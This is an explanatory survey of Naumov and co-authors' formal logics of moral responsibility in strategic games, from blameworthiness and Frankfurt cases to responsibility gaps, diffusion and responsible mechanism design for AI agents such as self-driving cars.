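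Suppose a is blamable for φ. Then a had an action d known to make φ false, and by taking d, a would have seen to ¬φ. The action a actually took allowed φ to come true, so taking it never amounts to seeing to ¬φ. The actual action therefore guaranteed "a does not see to ¬φ", and d would have made that statement false, so both conditions for seeing to it are met. Conversely, if the formula is true, its outer ST requires some play on which a sees to ¬φ, and a's action on that play is the missed strategy.

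Naumov and Tao proved that the reverse definition is impossible, using two games in which Alice is the only player. In both, action a always leads to outcome 1, and action c may lead to outcome 1 or outcome 2. Action b works like a in one game and like c in the other. If Alice takes b and outcome 1 follows, she has seen to that outcome only in the game where b works like a. Yet formulas about blame and prior knowledge have the same truth value in both games on this play, because blame depends on whether some action would have prevented a statement from being true, and b prevents nothing that a or c does not.

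The journal version, Naumov and Tao (2023), *Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games*, renames blameworthiness "counterfactual responsibility". It also presents a sound and complete logic of seeing-to-it and knowledge.

### A limit on sacrifice

Even an agent who knew how to prevent an outcome may have a good excuse if doing so would have cost too much. Cao and Naumov (2022), in *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games*, therefore give every action a cost and ask whether a coalition could have prevented φ for at most s. (The title comes from a book by the philosopher Shelly Kagan.)

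Their example has two players, Alice and Bob. Alice's actions a₁, a₂ and a₃ cost her 100, 5 and 0, and Bob's actions b₁, b₂ and b₃ cost him 10, 3 and 0. Alice can prevent a fire on her own only with a₁, and Bob cannot prevent it on his own. But if Alice takes a₂ and Bob takes b₂, they prevent it at a joint cost of 5 + 3 = 8.

Suppose that they take a₂ and b₃ and a fire starts. If the limit is 100, Alice is blamable, because she could have taken a₁. If the limit is 50, she is not, but Alice and Bob are blamable as a coalition, and they remain so down to a limit of 8. Formally, C is blamable for φ at limit s if

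- φ is true,
- the members of C have actions with a total cost of at most s that make φ false whatever the others do, and
- no smaller coalition contained in C has such actions at that limit.

Because of the last condition, raising the limit can also end a coalition's blame. At 100 the pair is no longer blamable, since Alice alone could have prevented the fire. The corresponding axiom therefore guarantees only that if C is blamable at some limit, then C or a coalition contained in it is blamable at any higher limit. Joint Responsibility still holds, with the two limits added together.

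Each player must have an action that costs nothing. Otherwise, someone who could save a life for 100 or let the person die for 99 would seem to sacrifice 100 by saving the life, when the real difference is 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who had earlier used the cost of prevention to measure degrees of blame, compare that cost with what the agents actually spent. Cao and Naumov grant that this is sometimes better. If a company bought a $100,000 safety device when one for $100,001 would have prevented an accident, it saved only a dollar, and it seems wrong to excuse it because prevention cost $100,001. If it had spent the $100,000 on a warehouse instead, the full cost of prevention would be the more sensible measure.

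Because the definition adds up costs, it also does not distinguish between different ways of dividing the same total among individuals. A total of $1,999,999 for a million people may mean about $2 each, or $1,000,000 for one person and $1 for everyone else.

Naumov and his co-authors also adapted the idea of blame to other settings. In *Blameworthiness in Security Games* (2019), Naumov and Tao study attackers who observe a defender's strategy before choosing a target, and show that the defender's blame can be defined in terms of the attacker's. Their *Duty to warn in strategic games* (2020) concerns a coalition that knew how another coalition could have prevented an outcome. In *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (2019), Naumov and Yew add an operator for choices between bad alternatives and prove that it cannot be defined in terms of blameworthiness.

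### Frankfurt's objection

Naumov and Tao base their definition on the principle of alternative possibilities, under which people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Some of the papers call it Frankfurt's principle, although the philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated it in 1969 to argue that it is false.

In Frankfurt's best-known kind of example, Black wants Jones to kill Smith and can make him do it, but will intervene only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones knows nothing of this and shoots Smith for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided killing Smith, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

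In the simplest formal version, Jones has two actions, "shoot" and "waver", and there are two plays, (shoot, dead) and (waver, dead). "Smith is dead" is true on both plays because Black takes over if Jones wavers. Jones has no action that prevents the death, so he is not blamable for it. He does not see to it either, because it is unavoidable.

Jones does not know about Black, and the 2021 definitions can account for this by adding an initial state without Black that Jones cannot distinguish from the actual one. In the added state, Smith lives if Jones wavers. Jones is still not blamable, since wavering does not save Smith in both states. But he now sees to Smith's death, because shooting leads to it in both states and Smith lives on one of the plays. Naumov and Tao chose their avoidability condition with a similar case in mind, in which someone shoots a terminally ill person without knowing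 that the person is about to die.

Jones thus has seeing-to-it responsibility, in line with Frankfurt's view that he is responsible, but only because he does not know about Black. If he knows about Black and still shoots for his own reasons, neither form of responsibility applies, and it is hard to see why knowing should excuse him.

Defenders of the principle often reply that Jones did have a small alternative. He could not have prevented Smith's death, but he could have avoided killing Smith of his own accord. The logic can express this because its formulas describe plays. "Jones shoots without Black's intervention" is true on (shoot, dead) and false on (waver, dead), so Jones is blamable for it even under the 2018 definition. The philosopher John Martin Fischer called such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and argued that they are too slight to explain why Jones is responsible.

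Naumov and Tao acknowledged in 2018 that the principle has many limitations, such as in cases of coercion, and in 2021 they defended it as a common starting point for discussions of responsibility. This understates Frankfurt's conclusion that the principle is false. Their original definition also goes further than the principle, which makes the ability to do otherwise necessary for responsibility, by making the ability to prevent a statement from being true sufficient for blame when the statement is true. An executioner who spares a prisoner is therefore "blamable" for the prisoner's survival. The formulas are more plausible as a description of who had control over an outcome, and the later name "counterfactual responsibility" suits them better. On that reading, Frankfurt's case does not refute the logic, but it does mean that someone can be morally responsible even when nobody is "blamable".

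Other formal accounts depart from the principle to different degrees. Yazdanpanah and colleagues also ask whether a coalition could have prevented the outcome. Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, credits them with the definition for games in which agents move one after another, where the order of moves can decide who is responsible. Under their definition, Jones would not be responsible for the death if he could not have prevented it at any point. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, distinguish players who knew they could affect the outcome from players who caused it, perhaps unknowingly. They divide a coalition's responsibility among its members using the Shapley value, a standard way of sharing the gains of cooperation.

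Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern base responsibility on causation. In their account, a person is fully responsible for an outcome if, with the relevant facts about what others did held fixed, it would not have happened without that person's action. Jones is fully responsible because Black did not intervene and, with that held fixed, Smith would have lived if Jones had not fired. If the outcome would depend on the person's action only after k other changes, the degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees require that a person contributed to the outcome and had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing, which is a weaker condition than being able to prevent the outcome.

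Both accounts also differ from Naumov and Tao's in how they treat Ann and Bob. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, if Ann shuts her gate and Bob leaves his open, Bob is fully responsible for the dog's escape and Ann is not responsible. If both leave their gates open, each is responsible to degree 1/2, because the escape depends on each gate only if the other is shut. On Braham and van Hees's account, Bob is responsible whenever he leaves his gate open, since he could have avoided contributing by shutting it.

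## Southampton and the design of accountable group decisions (2021 to 2026)

Naumov probably moved to the University of Southampton in 2021. The university's repository received a copy of *Two Forms of Responsibility in Strategic Games* on 11 November 2021, and his older university profile lists him in the Agents, Interaction and Complexity research group, to which he still belongs. The group's head, Enrico Gerding, works on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems, according to his university page.

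Besides Tao, Naumov's main co-authors in these years are Junli Jiang, a logician at Southwest University in Chongqing, and Qi Shi, also at Southampton. Shi's *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* studies games in which agents move one after another. Counterfactual responsibility (the agent could have prevented the outcome) carries over easily to such games, but seeing-to-it responsibility (the agent's own action made the outcome unavoidable) does not, and Shi combined two earlier definitions of it that were each inadequate alone. Shi and Naumov later developed the paper into a journal article.

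The papers on blameworthiness are about who is to blame in a given game, while the newer ones are about how to set up the game. A decision mechanism specifies who chooses what, in which order and with what information, and a designer can change all of these.

### Decisions for which nobody is responsible

A mechanism's responsibility gap is the set of outcomes for which no single agent is responsible. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) determined which mechanisms have no gap when only counterfactual responsibility is counted.

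They represent a mechanism as a tree. At each step the agents choose simultaneously, and every path ends in Yes or No. To find where an agent can force Yes, they start a list with the Yes endings and work backwards. They keep adding steps at which the agent has an action that leads to something already on the list, whatever the others do. An agent is responsible for a No if the path to it passed through a step on that agent's list. An agent is a dictator at any step where the agent can force either Yes or No.

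Their example is a US Senate with only two senators, who vote by paper ballot, and a Vice President who breaks ties. If the senators disagree, the Vice President is a dictator and is responsible for the result. If both vote yes, nobody is responsible. Neither senator could have stopped the bill alone, because a single no vote would have sent the decision to the Vice President. The Vice President could not have stopped it either, because there was no tie to break.

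In another example, a dean can decide a question or leave it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member can force a result, so none is ever responsible. But the dean is responsible even for the committee's decisions, because the dean could have decided the opposite.

Naumov and Tao call a mechanism an elected dictatorship if every path passes through a step at which someone is a dictator. Different paths may have different dictators. They prove that when everyone knows all earlier moves, a mechanism has no gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

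One direction is easy, because a dictator on the path could have forced the opposite outcome. For the other direction, on any path through a mechanism without a gap, somebody is responsible for the outcome, so at some step somebody could force an outcome. Suppose that at the first such step Ann can force Yes but not No. If she follows her strategy for Yes, the others can respond so that she never becomes able to force No. The outcome is then Yes, and somebody must be responsible for it, so somebody could have forced No at some step. Nobody could do so from Ann's step onwards, because Ann herself was never able to force No and her ability to force Yes prevented anyone else from forcing it. Nobody could do so earlier either, because Ann's step was the first at which anyone could force an outcome. This contradiction shows that Ann can also force No, which makes her a dictator.

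A casting vote is enough to make someone a dictator, in the theorem's sense, for a moment. The theorem depends on there being only two outcomes. If one person strikes a name from a list of three candidates and another picks one of the remaining two, the first person could have prevented any given choice, so there is no responsibility gap. Yet neither person is ever a dictator, because neither can guarantee whichever of the three candidates they like.

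Hidden information complicates the result. In 2017 two candidates for an English county council drew straws after a tied vote. The loser had a winning strategy, which was to draw the other straw, but did not know which straw that was. Naumov and Tao therefore do not hold the loser responsible, as in their work on blame, and they define two kinds of dictator. An epistemic dictator knows how to force either outcome. A semi-epistemic dictator knows how to force one outcome and has a strategy to force the other, but may not know which strategy that is.

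If every path has an epistemic dictator, there is no gap. If there is no gap, every path has at least a semi-epistemic dictator. Neither statement holds in reverse. For instance, if Bob may also concede instead of drawing, he is a semi-epistemic dictator because he knows how to lose and has some way to win, but nobody is responsible when he draws the short straw.

### Decisions for which several people are responsible

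Diffusion of responsibility occurs when more than one agent is responsible for the same outcome. Naumov and his co-authors usually treat it as a defect because each agent can blame the others or leave it to the others to act.

*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) takes its main example from the US Constitution, treating Congress as a single agent. Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The President could have made the bill law by signing it, and Congress could have by overriding the veto, so both are responsible for its failure. In the American colonies, a law needed the consent of every party involved, which in some colonies included the English King, so all of them were responsible for every law that passed.

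The paper covers mechanisms in which agents act in turn and know all earlier moves. It proves that any such mechanism without diffusion is an elected dictatorship, and that if there are only two agents, one of them is a dictator from the start. Diffusion can arise, for example, when the last agent can choose Yes or No and a different agent could have ended the process earlier with Yes. If the last agent chooses No, both could have prevented it. In their proof, Naumov and Tao first shrink the mechanism by merging steps that make no difference to anyone's power. They then show that in the smallest equivalent mechanism, whoever makes the last decision on any path can choose among all the outcomes.

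The result for two agents then follows from treating the process as a game. Every path reaches a step at which one of the two becomes a dictator, and the first to do so wins. In a finite game of this kind, one player always has a winning strategy. That player can be sure of becoming a dictator and then choosing either outcome, which amounts to being a dictator from the start.

For yes-or-no decisions made in turn, the two theorems together imply that a mechanism without diffusion also has no gap. A mechanism without a gap can still have diffusion. This is true of lawmaking under the Constitution, where Congress is a dictator because it can reject a bill or pass it and override any veto. The result doesn't apply to a majority vote by secret ballot, because the votes are simultaneous. With three or more voters, such a vote has neither diffusion nor a dictator, but only because no individual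 is ever responsible for the outcome.

### Responsibility for the gap

In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if first a board and then the governor support it. If the board refuses, nobody is counterfactually responsible for the execution. The board could not have guaranteed clemency, because the governor might have refused, and the governor never had the power to grant it. However, the board could have prevented this gap in responsibility by supporting the prisoner, because the governor would then have been responsible for any execution. Shi introduced the term "higher-order responsibility" for cases like this, and the board has second-order responsibility.

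*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) extends the idea using three factories on a river. Each factory has 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. Factories A, B and C decide in that order whether to dump their pollutant.

| Who dumps | Who is responsible | Order of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| only C | C | first |
| B but not A, whatever C does | B | second |
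| A, whatever B and C do | A | third |

C could have saved the fish if the others had not dumped anything. B could not, since C might still have dumped, but B could have ensured that C would be responsible. A could have ensured that B or C would be responsible for any death, at the first or second order.

Jiang and Naumov prove that with n agents who each act once, responsibility up to order n always closes the gap if some combination of actions is harmless. Shi's earlier bound, which covers a more general class of games, would require orders up to 2ⁿ − 1 here. For ten agents, that is 1,023 instead of 10. In both the clemency and the factory example, seeing-to-it responsibility identifies the same party more directly, because the board's refusal and the first factory's dumping each make the harm unavoidable. Higher orders mainly interest those who want to define all responsibility by the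 ability to prevent something.

A designer may also want to know whether a lower order d is enough for a particular mechanism. Order 1 is enough if, for every harmful combination of actions, there is an agent with an alternative action that prevents harm for all later actions of the others. This condition has three alternating parts ("for every", "there is", "for all"), so the problem belongs to a class called Π₃. Each further order adds two parts. For order d, the problem is Πₖ-complete, where k = 2d + 1, which means that it belongs to the class Πₖ and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would prove that P = NP.

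These results assume that a short logical formula describes which combinations of actions are harmful. If the whole tree is given instead, Shi's method checks for gaps in polynomial time, but the tree grows exponentially with the number of agents. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) shows that checking for diffusion is only Π₂-complete. Checking that a mechanism has neither diffusion nor a gap is also Π₂-complete, which unexpectedly makes it easier, in this classification, than checking for a gap alone.

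### Responsible mechanism design

Economists design mechanisms so that self-interested agents will produce a good, fair or efficient result. In *Responsible Mechanism Design*, Naumov (2026) proposes a new branch of the subject, whose aim would be to make individuals accountable for what a group decides. The paper is his fullest statement on AI.

He argues that people have kept to simple procedures, such as majority rule, consensus and hierarchy, because they communicate too slowly for complex coordination and avoid rules they cannot grasp intuitively. AI agents have neither limitation. He expects, for example, protocols between self-driving cars to replace road rules based on traffic signs and let cars cross intersections without stopping. His other reason for starting now is that researchers have defined responsibility precisely enough for designers to use the definitions and for AI agents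 to reason about their own responsibility.

Suppose two self-driving lorries, a and b, are approaching an intersection, and lorry a is further away. Each can slow down or keep its speed, and they avoid a collision only if a slows down and b keeps its speed.

| Lorry a | Lorry b | Collision? | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| slows down | keeps speed | no | – |
| slows down | slows down | yes | b |
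| keeps speed | keeps speed | yes | a |
| keeps speed | slows down | yes | a and b |

Neither lorry can guarantee safety alone, so neither is ever counterfactually responsible. But when both slow down, b saw to the collision, because b's action made it certain and a's did not. If the vehicles are shorter cars that collide only when a keeps its speed and b slows down, either could have prevented the collision alone, so both are counterfactually responsible and neither saw to it.

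In this paper, an agent is responsible if either form applies, and usually only undesirable outcomes count. The paper on gaps uses only the counterfactual form, but applies it to every outcome. Some mechanisms therefore have a gap under one approach but not the other. To launch American Minuteman II missiles, the President must give the order and two officers must then turn their keys at the same time. Any of the three can prevent a launch, so there is no gap if only a launch counts as undesirable. But none of them can guarantee a launch alone, so there is a gap if the failure to launch counts too.

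How far a group can close the responsibility gap without a dictator also depends on how responsibility is defined. If agents act in turn, know all earlier moves and leave nothing to chance, then one of them must have made a harmful outcome unavoidable, unless it was unavoidable from the beginning. Acting in turn therefore closes the gap if seeing to it that an outcome occurs counts as being responsible for it.

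Naumov lists other properties a designer might want besides the absence of gaps and diffusion. One is that no agent is a dictator from the start. Another, distributed responsibility, requires every agent to be responsible in at least one possible outcome, so that all have a stake in the decision. A designer may also want to avoid fragmentation, Braham and van Hees's term for cases where different people are responsible for different aspects of an outcome. Naumov imagines hiring a researcher in AI ethics. An assistant shortlists only candidates with no background in ethics, and Naumov then picks one who has no background in AI either. The assistant is responsible for the new hire's lack of background in ethics, and Naumov for the lack of background in AI.

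### Order, hidden information and prohibitions

Two cars at the same distance from an intersection will collide if both slow down or if both keep their speed. If they choose simultaneously, neither can prevent a collision or make one certain, so nobody is responsible. If one car chooses first and sends its choice to the other by radio, the second can always do the opposite. This closes the responsibility gap without diffusion of responsibility, though the second car is always the responsible one.

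If three cars collide only when all three make the same choice, having them choose in turn diffuses responsibility. The second car can prevent a collision by choosing differently from the first, and the third can prevent it if the first two have made the same choice. Naumov solves this by hiding the first car's choice from the second. The second car then doesn't know how to prevent a collision, so only the third is responsible.

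This makes accountability clearer but removes a safeguard. Before the change, two cars could each knowingly prevent the collision, and afterwards only one can. If the third car's software fails, diffusion of responsibility would have been useful. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026), written with Sarah Mohsen, therefore has the opposite aim of making at least a given number of agents responsible for every harmful outcome.

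*A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) also distinguishes preventing harm from ensuring that someone is accountable for it, and adds prohibitions to the designer's tools. Three factories must each dump waste once every three days, and the fish die if all three do so on the same day. A law that guarantees the fish's survival when everyone obeys needs three bans, one for each day. To ensure only that someone is responsible if the fish die, it is enough to ban factory a from dumping on day 1. If all three dump on day 1, a has broken the law. If they all dump on day 2 or 3, b and c are both responsible, since either could have saved the fish by choosing day 1.

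The shorter law leaves the factories more freedom to coordinate, but the fish can die even if everyone obeys it. Finding the smallest law of either kind is NP-hard, so a fast exact method probably doesn't exist. Shi and Naumov show that known approximation algorithms for a standard graph problem can find reasonably small laws.

### The Uber example

Naumov's last tool is to change who controls which decision. His example is the Uber self-driving car that struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. In his account, Uber had designed the car to pass control to the human driver a few seconds before a collision.

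In the self-driving mode of his model, the autopilot alternates between driving, where a mistake leads to a collision, and deciding whether to hand control to the human, who can then drive safely or make a mistake and collide. If the human collides after a handover, both are counterfactually responsible, because each could have driven on safely. The human also saw to the collision. Naumov proposes letting the human decide when to take over. The human alone is then responsible for a crash after taking control, because the autopilot could not have guaranteed safety.

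The modified mechanism is not quite diffusion-free by the paper's own definitions, although the paper calls it that. Suppose the human has a chance to take over but leaves the autopilot in charge, and the autopilot crashes. The autopilot saw to the collision, and the human is counterfactually responsible because taking over and driving safely would have prevented it. In the original design, the autopilot alone would have been responsible for this crash. The change makes the human solely responsible for one kind of crash and partly responsible for another.

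It is doubtful whether a human driver deserves this. In the model, a person who receives control seconds before an impact has a strategy to prevent it if safe driving is an available action, regardless of reaction time or attention. Requiring the driver to know the strategy does not solve the problem, because a driver may know that braking is the right action and still be too slow.

In a footnote to their paper on gaps and diffusion, Jiang and Naumov write that responsibility for the actions of artificial agents should, for now, likely pass to their owners and manufacturers. If so, the original design divides responsibility for a crash after a handover between the driver and a company, while the changed design leaves it all with the driver. A manufacturer designing the mechanism would have an obvious interest in that result.

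Naumov does not discuss this objection directly, but he says that the right meaning of accountability depends on the application and mentions some alternatives that could answer it. One gives agents credit for their best efforts to prevent harm, and another considers how much they would have had to sacrifice to prevent it. He also suggests that systems involving AI may need to restrict accountability to proper moral agents, or else use collective or institutional responsibility. The last option could keep the company accountable, but the paper does not apply any of these alternatives to the Uber case.
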